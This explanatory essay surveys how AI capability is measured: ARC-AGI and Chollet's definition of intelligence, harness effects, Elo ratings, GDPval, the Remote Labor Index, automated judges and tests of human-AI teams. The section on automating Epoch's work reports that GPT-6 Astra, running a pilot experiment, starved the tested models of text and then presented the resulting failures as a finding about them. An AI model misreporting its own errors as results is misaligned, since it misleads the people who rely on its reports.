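Universal intelligence counts only rewards, so it gives an agent full credit for skills that its designers built in. Chollet objected to this kind of accounting in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how hard the tasks are to generalize to. In simplified form:

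intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × generalization difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Priors are the useful information a system has before it starts learning a task, and experience is the useful information it receives while learning. Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that the training examples don't contain.

Suppose two players reach the same level at a new card game, but one needed 1 unit of experience and the other needed 9. If skill, generalization difficulty and priors are all 1 for both players, their scores are 1/2 and 1/10, so the first is five times as intelligent by this measure.

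The formula discounts skill that developers gain by adding training data. More data can raise a system's skill, but it also counts as more experience and usually makes the test cases more similar to the training cases. A program that has stored every answer scores zero however well it performs, because it doesn't have to generalize. Rules written by programmers count as priors, so Deep Blue would score low for its chess.

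These quantities are defined through program length, so nobody can calculate them exactly either. It is also unclear how much of a language model's training text is useful experience for a given puzzle. Chollet therefore designed a test on which priors and experience should be roughly equal for everyone. ARC-AGI puzzles need only what psychologists call core knowledge, which people have from early childhood. *ARC-AGI-3* lists the elements of this knowledge as objects that persist and collide, basic geometry, intuitive physics, and the recognition that some things pursue goals. The test contains no words, numbers or cultural symbols.

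Chollet's definition of intelligence doesn't depend on how engineers build a system, but it does depend on people, because the priors it assumes are human ones. A machine that had never dealt with objects would start at a disadvantage, even if it learned extremely well. Chollet accepted this because he thought that general intelligence has meaning only relative to a range of tasks, and he chose the range that people can handle.

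### ARC-AGI-1 and reasoning models

The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse, with GPT-3 scoring 0% that year and GPT-4o about 5% in 2024, even though the best-known models doubled their MMLU scores over the same period. In the 2024 contest, the best result rose from 33% to 55.5%, according to ARC Prize (2024). Much of this gain came from test-time training, in which a program adjusts a model's weights using each puzzle's examples before the model answers.

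In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% at a cost of about $20 per puzzle. With 172 times as much computation, it scored 87.5%. At the same rate, that would have cost about $3,400 per puzzle, but ARC Prize later thought the real figure was closer to ten times that. Paying a person to solve a puzzle cost around $5. OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on part of the public puzzle set, so the format was not new to it.

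"ARC-AGI-3" describes the first version of ARC-AGI as the only benchmark at the time that precisely identified the arrival of fluid reasoning in leading AI systems. The jump in scores from 5% is good evidence that the test responded to a real change in method. But it was probably not the only benchmark to do so, because scores on a mathematical olympiad qualifying exam had already risen sharply from GPT-4o to o1.

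Costs fell quickly after that. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.5% at $2.33 per puzzle. Some very small systems also did well for their size. ARC Prize lists a model with 7 million parameters that scored about 45%, and another system that scored 20% to 34% without any earlier training. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small model from scratch in an hour and a half, and it scored 44% on the public puzzles.

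Under Chollet's definition, a system like this could be more intelligent than a large language model that scores twice as high, because it has had far less experience. The leaderboard can't show this, since it plots scores against cost, not training data. Vakde argues that the first version is still not saturated as a test of learning from few examples, if one excludes language models and systems trained on large numbers of artificial puzzles.

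### ARC-AGI-2 and its overfitting

The second version, from March 2025, kept the coloured grids but required more steps of reasoning. The best contest entry that year scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize. Claude Opus 4.8 later reached 72% at $2.74. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the next contest's winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% without internet access and that three other teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize.

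Very different methods have made progress on the ARC-AGI benchmark. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Several agents write and test programs for each puzzle, using an open language model compressed to fit on four graphics processors. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes a program that uses no neural network and searches for short rules that explain the examples. It scored 13.33% on the public puzzles, at $0.000035 per puzzle. That score was close to the third-best in the 2025 contest, though the contest used a different set of puzzles.

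The foundation suspects that leading models had in effect practised for both versions. A developer can have a model invent and solve new puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that worked, repeating this millions of times. While solving one puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly referred to the colours that ARC-AGI assigns to each number, although its instructions mentioned neither the colours nor the test. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC-AGI material, but it doesn't show how much that raised its score. Keeping some puzzles hidden gave little protection, because they resemble the public ones.

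### Scoring and results on ARC-AGI-3

The third version consists of small games without instructions. Its designers considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. They also designed the hidden games to differ from the public ones.

A system's score on each level compares its number of actions with the median among the people who completed it:

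level score = (human actions / system's actions)²

Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the weights are 1/15, 2/15 and so on, up to 5/15. A system that finishes all five levels with twice the human number of actions scores 25%. A system that completes only the first three levels, matching the human number of actions on each, scores 40%. Each level's score is capped slightly above 100% so that one very fast level can't dominate the game's score. The game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

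The score counts only moves in the game as actions, not reasoning, calculations or tool use. It therefore measures how much experience of the game a system needs. This is closer to Chollet's definition of intelligence than the percentage of puzzles solved, but it leaves out everything the system learned before the game started.

At launch in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores on all three versions:

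| Model | Listed in 2026 | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
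| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The highest of these scores depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, called a provider adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness, according to Faisal. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard harness, 81.2%.

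OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that these two features tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's scores without any change to the model. Its low official score had apparently reflected forgetting as well as weak reasoning. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception limits systems on these games more than planning does. "ARC-AGI-3", however, rules out perception as the obstacle because a custom harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game. The same harness left it at 0% on another game.

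Custom harnesses can also supply human insight. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that has models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game and use it to plan. The models reached 99% on the public games in July, when the best verified score on the hidden games was 7.78%. When a game went badly, the researchers reran it with another model and kept the better result. The foundation doesn't count public scores as evidence of progress, partly because a program that replays human moves gets 100%.

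ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Its best run cost about $18,800 for 55 hidden games, or $342 per game, compared with about $13 per game in basic pay for human participants. The foundation also priced the electricity a brain uses at 0.067 cents per game. Comparing that with $342 would exaggerate the difference, because the model's price covers chips, staff and profit as well as power.

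### Arguments over replacing the test

Chollet's definition doesn't mention coloured grids, so its supporters can replace a worn-out version of the benchmark without giving up the definition, just as physicists replaced mercury thermometers without giving up on temperature. Scores on the first version also changed as the definition would suggest. They hardly moved while developers added training data, then rose when systems began to adapt to each new puzzle. When the foundation launched the third version, it stated that a perfect score would not prove that AGI had arrived, so it didn't change the standard after the fact.

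The thermometer comparison is weaker than it looks, because good thermometers agree where their ranges overlap. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small are tied on version 1 and two points apart on version 2, but 70 points apart on version 3. GPT-5.6 is ahead of Claude Opus 5 on version 2 and far behind it on version 3. Some of these differences may come from the harness, which the results table doesn't name. Unless the harness explains most of them, version 3 measures something that the first two versions largely miss.

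Critics can also point to how the tests are designed. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI". If designers look for tasks that current systems fail, low scores at launch partly reflect that selection, as they did for WinoGrande. The gaps have also been closing faster. Systems took about five years to pass 85% on the first version, just over 15 months to reach 92.5% on the second, and less than six months to go from below 1% to 99.9% on the third.

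ARC Prize had expected machines to need more actions than people even after they could finish the games, and it acknowledges that this prediction was wrong. The mistake counts in favour of the third version as a test, because the test could produce a result its makers didn't expect. But the mistake also counts against the idea that they had identified a lasting difference between people and AI.

The strongest reason to say that the measure failed is that no version of it measures experience from training. A model may have practised on millions of similar puzzles while the people in the human sample had none of that practice, and the score doesn't adjust for the difference. No result has contradicted the definition, but a result could hardly do so while half of the definition's denominator is unmeasured. The scores show that by September 2026 an AI system could learn unfamiliar, self-contained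 games in fewer moves than a typical successful human player, but not whether it learns efficiently when its training is counted as experience.

A contest with fixed training data would come closer to Chollet's definition of intelligence. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on version 2's public leaderboard, well below the leading systems. The foundation instead plans to launch a fourth version in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas, not just known ones. If nobody has had an idea before, there is no median number of human actions to compare against, so the designers will need a different human reference.

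## Judging results without a human test score

People can often check the solution to a problem that no one had solved before, so they can judge it without a human score. They can also judge ordinary tasks by the result, whatever method the system used. For example, a chess program wins or loses, and a client accepts or rejects a design.

### Elo ratings and games

The Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, rates players by their results against one another. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score is

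E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A player rated 2,000 has an expected score of 0.76 against a player rated 1,800, or about 76 points in 100 games. After each game, a player's rating changes in proportion to the difference between their actual and expected scores. If a difference of 1 changes a rating by 20 points, the stronger player gains 4.8 rating points after a win and loses 15.2 after a defeat.

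Elo ratings depend only on game results, so they could still be used when the methods behind chess engines changed. For decades the best engines combined fast search with a hand-written formula for evaluating positions, as Deep Blue did. DeepMind's AlphaZero instead used a neural network trained on games against itself, and it searched far fewer positions. In a 1,000-game match that DeepMind reported in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games against Stockfish, a leading search engine, lost 6 and drew 839. That score of 57% puts it about 52 Elo points ahead. Stockfish's developers later added a neural network to their own engine, and the same rating lists could rank the old and new versions together without anyone having to write new test questions.

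Draws limit how large a rating lead can get, which is a kind of saturation. An engine that wins 10% of its games and draws the rest leads by only 35 rating points, and even a perfect player would gain no lead over an opponent that never makes a losing mistake. Organizers of engine tournaments get more decisive games by starting from unbalanced positions, but the ratings then measure play from those positions.

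Like values on Epoch AI's index, Elo ratings have no natural zero, so the ratings of engines that play only each other can't be compared directly with people's. A rating also doesn't predict performance outside the game, and people who once treated chess as a test of general intelligence were wrong to do so.

For a single-player game, testers can use the win rate at a fixed difficulty. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs of the card game Slay the Spire at the basic difficulty but 17% at the hardest, where top human players win an estimated 85%. The game is nearly a decade old, so the model had probably read a lot about it. In a sequel released in 2026, Astra won 35% at the hardest setting, which is easier than the original's, and top players won about 95%. The top players' odds of winning were about 28 times Astra's in the original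 and 35 times in the sequel. The slightly wider gap in the sequel is consistent with prior knowledge having helped Astra a little in the original, but the human figures are too rough to be sure.

### Finished work compared with a professional's

Epoch AI suggests submitting AI work to venues where people already judge each other's work, such as law reviews and short-story contests. In an early example, the official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad marked AI solutions by the same criteria they used for the students. Such judges have had decades to refine their standards. Most jobs have no such competition, so researchers have had to build something similar.

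In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues present OpenAI's benchmark of the same name, which uses tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Other experts compare a model's output with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and say which is better. In updated results, several models won or tied more than 50% of the comparisons, and the best won or tied about 74%.

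Because ties count as successes, 50% is not quite parity. If a share t of comparisons are ties, two equally good workers each score

(1 + t) / 2

If a model and the professionals did equally good work and 20% of comparisons were ties, each would win or tie 60% of the time. A model that wins or ties 74% of the time would be level with the professionals only if 48% of its comparisons were ties, so the experts probably preferred its work more often than they preferred the professionals'.

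In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1's win rate varied widely by file type. It won 14% of comparisons on plain-text tasks, 46% on PDFs and 48% on PowerPoint slides, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025). Its layouts may have impressed the judges, or the plain-text tasks may have been harder.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on whole freelance projects, including architecture, video, product design and data analysis. The researchers bought most of the 240 projects from freelancers, along with the client's brief, the input files and the finished work. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. Judges compared the agent's work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share that passed. The researchers first tried detailed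 checklists, but a design could satisfy a checklist and still fall below professional standards.

The judges agreed with each other more than 94% of the time, but high agreement is expected when agents almost always fail. Two judges who each accepted a random 3% of projects would also agree 94% of the time.

The best agent in October 2025 had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects. In July 2026 Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives 16.1%, a difference of about one project.) Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. The rise is too large to be chance, but it isn't all due to better models, because the July agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticized their drafts.

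GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both compare AI with paid professionals, yet their best results are 74% and 16%. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects are longer and involve more drawing, animation and 3D modelling, and their pass mark is acceptance by a client. Whether AI is "as good as a professional" therefore depends heavily on the profession and on how large a piece of its work is tested. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, note that the tasks in both tests are well defined and fairly self-contained. They expect scores to rise with real usefulness, but a high score would not mean that AI could do the whole job.

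METR's method did not work on the freelance projects because agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects took people longer. The Center for AI Safety therefore doesn't report a time horizon. Agents still could not transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they finished in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

### Judges calibrated on older models

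Human judges are expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated one, an AI agent that opens both versions of a project and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. Its developers adjusted its strictness until it matched the human verdicts on four earlier models, then tried it on two newer ones:

| Models | Passed by human judges | Passed by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models, used for the adjustment | 3.3% | about 3% |
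| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The automated judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a correlation of 0.90, but it overstated the newest models' performance by a factor of two to three. Human-calibrated tests can fail in the same way.

In one of GPT-5.5's projects, the client had asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. When a human architect delivers a convincing picture, the 3D model is probably sound, because architects normally make the picture from the model. GPT-5.5's picture wasn't made that way, and only a judge who opened the 3D file would have noticed. People who judge AI work by habits they learned from judging people could miss flaws like this.

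### Maintainers and employers

Software projects already have judges of this sort. A maintainer reads each proposed change and decides whether to accept it into the project, or "merge" it. The coding company Cognition launched *FrontierCode 2.0* in October 2026 to grade AI-written changes by whether the maintainer would merge them. This standard is stricter than passing automatic tests, because a change can work and still be hard to read or clash with the rest of the program. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 49.1%, in the comparison Anthropic published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

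Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model received about as much background as a new employee, had its own workspace and Google account, and got one attempt without help. Graders used the criteria that staff would have to meet, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

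Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. They stress that a task scored at 65% has still failed, because somebody has to find and fix the mistakes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so little text that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models.

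The November round included newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly tied at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index. The index may miss something that matters in office work. But 17 points on 11 tasks equals about two whole tasks, and with one attempt at each task, luck could account for part of the gap.

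An all-or-nothing standard can also make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each one independently. If it has an 82% chance of meeting each requirement, it completes about 2% of such tasks. At 95% it completes 36%, and at 99% it completes 82%. Models could therefore improve for years while completing almost no tasks before the completion rate rises rapidly.

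Epoch AI had already removed a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Removing mastered tasks keeps a test informative, but the average then covers only work that AI can't yet do. Removing one task out of 12 makes little difference here (a leading score of 65% would have been about 68% with the task included), but if a test keeps dropping tasks, its scores could stay flat while AI takes over more of the job.

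### Problems nobody had solved

A system's answer to an unsolved problem can't come from memory, because nobody had the answer. Mathematics has many such problems, and some have a record of numerical results going back decades.

Progress in matrix multiplication can be measured by speed instead of a human test score. An n-by-n matrix is a square table of numbers, and the school method for multiplying two of them takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81, and later researchers lowered the exponent to about 2.37. Many expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25. In November it published an AI-generated proof that no method can have a lower exponent, as Andreas Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not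 2* (2026). With the new method, doubling n for very large matrices multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 5.2 for the previous best method and 8 for the school method.

Judging the result requires no human baseline beyond the history of the problem, and the result would count equally if a person had found it. But the exponent now can't fall any further, so researchers can't use it to compare the next two AI systems.

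Factoring leaves more room for progress. In 1991 RSA Laboratories began publishing large numbers, each the product of two primes, and challenging people to find the primes. Anyone can check an answer with one multiplication. The public record had been 829 bits since 2020. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits on 3 September with the company's Devin agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits on 19 September with Claude. An 896-bit number is 8% longer than an 829-bit one, but factoring it takes about seven times as much work, by the usual estimate for the best known method.

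Factoring records are older than language models, so nobody could have designed this measure around them. But a factoring record reflects more than ability. The agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics processors and ran it on idle machines. The people involved chose the target and had the hardware, and the old record may have lasted six years partly because few people thought a new one was worth the computing time. The new record therefore shows what somebody with an agent and many idle machines could do, but not how much of the improvement came from each.

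A single achievement also doesn't show a system's success rate. If a company announces five solved problems, readers need to know whether its systems tried ten or ten thousand, how much help people gave, and what the failures cost. There is also no common unit for comparing a proof about matrices with the factors of a number. And success on one problem can be a poor guide to similar work. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked leading models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, the best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain.

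Researchers can calculate a success rate if they fix a list of problems in advance. Epoch AI did this with FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve but whose solutions a computer can check. Once someone publishes a solution, later models may learn it, so each problem can test originality only once. Epoch AI also recommends optimization problems, such as making a program run faster, because scores can keep rising after they pass the best human result.

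### Measuring people and AI together

Most people use AI as an assistant, and a model that works well alone isn't always the best assistant. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should measure what people and AI achieve together. One of their reasons is that developers improve whatever benchmarks reward, so tests that pit AI against people encourage systems that replace workers, while tests of teams would encourage systems that ask useful questions, admit uncertainty and help their users learn.

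The model that scores highest on its own may not be the one that helps people most. Kulveit and colleagues cite a study by Bansal and others in which making an AI system as accurate as possible could lower the performance of the human-AI team, because people couldn't tell when to trust the system. For example, suppose a person answers 80% of questions correctly. Model A is right 90% of the time but gives no sign of which answers are wrong, so a person who always accepts its answers gets 90%. Model B is right only 85% of the time but marks a fifth of its answers as doubtful, including all its mistakes. The person accepts the other 80% of answers, which are all right, and gets 80% of the doubtful ones right, for a total of 96%.

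How people use a model also matters. In another study, non-experts produced work closer to expert quality when a language model commented on their drafts. Experts did worse when the model wrote the first draft, because they stayed too close to it. Tests for dangerous capabilities often already measure people and models working together, since the concern is what a person could do with a model's help.

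Kulveit and colleagues propose a first experiment with real software faults and four conditions: a person alone, AI alone, a human-AI team working together live, and a human-AI team taking turns. Researchers would record how many faults each condition fixed and how fast. They would also check whether people overrode the AI at the right times and whether they worked better without help afterwards. The AI-alone condition would show when the human partner no longer improves the result.

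Kulveit and colleagues want to keep solo tests, which are cheap and answer a different question from team tests. Team tests need many participants, and their results depend on how skilled those participants are at working with AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest using simulated people for quick trials and real people for systems close to release. They accept that simulations probably miss fatigue, emotions and many human biases.

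The participants are a bigger problem than the cost when researchers track progress over several years. People learn to use AI better, so a team's results can improve while the model stays the same. Researchers could separate the two effects by testing new participants with an old model, if its developer still offers it. Team tests are therefore a strong choice for measuring how useful a model is now, but a weaker one for measuring AI alone over the long run.

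### Price, adoption and ease of checking

Critics can object that results in the world reflect much besides capability. This is clearly true of adoption. In a survey by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, one in five workers said that AI now did all or most of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. That share measures use, and it could double without any new model if employers approved a tool or staff learned about it.

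Price matters even in tests with a fixed set of tasks. The Remote Labor Index allowed $150 per project for Claude Fable 5 and $50 for the other two models. If every attempt had used its full allowance, each accepted project would have cost about $950 with Fable 5 and $600 with Claude Opus 4.8, compared with an average of $633 for a freelancer. Fable 5 had the highest automation rate but would have been the most expensive way to get the work done. Actual costs were lower because most attempts stopped before the limit, but they exclude the client's time spent checking which projects are acceptable.

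Mazeika and colleagues also propose a measure called autoflation, the percentage saved by using the cheapest successful method for each project. Suppose three projects cost $100, $200 and $700 from freelancers, and AI can do only the second, for $20. The total falls from $1,000 to $820, so autoflation is 18%, while the automation rate is 33%. The formula leaves out the cost of failed attempts. A buyer who spent $20 trying AI on each of the three projects would pay $860 and save 14%.

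Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that price should decide which tasks a test includes. Many tasks can't justify the cost of the best model, they say, so a test of leading models should concentrate on valuable fields such as chip design and finance rather than follow each sector's share of GDP, as GDPval does. This makes sense for a buyer of expensive models, but it has a drawback for measuring progress, because the list of worthwhile tasks changes whenever prices do.

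Testers can mostly answer the price objection by keeping the tasks fixed and publishing the budget with each score. Ease of checking is harder to correct for. It probably helps explain why the models METR tested did worse on tasks that needed judgment, and it also determines which results people can count. Proofs and prime factors are among the easiest work to check. Even the Remote Labor Index, which uses human judges, left out projects that involve dealing with other people and work whose effects take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. A manager's decision to enter a new market may take years to prove right or wrong, and by then nobody can say what another decision would have achieved. AI could be improving at such work faster or more slowly than at freelance design, and none of these measures would show it.
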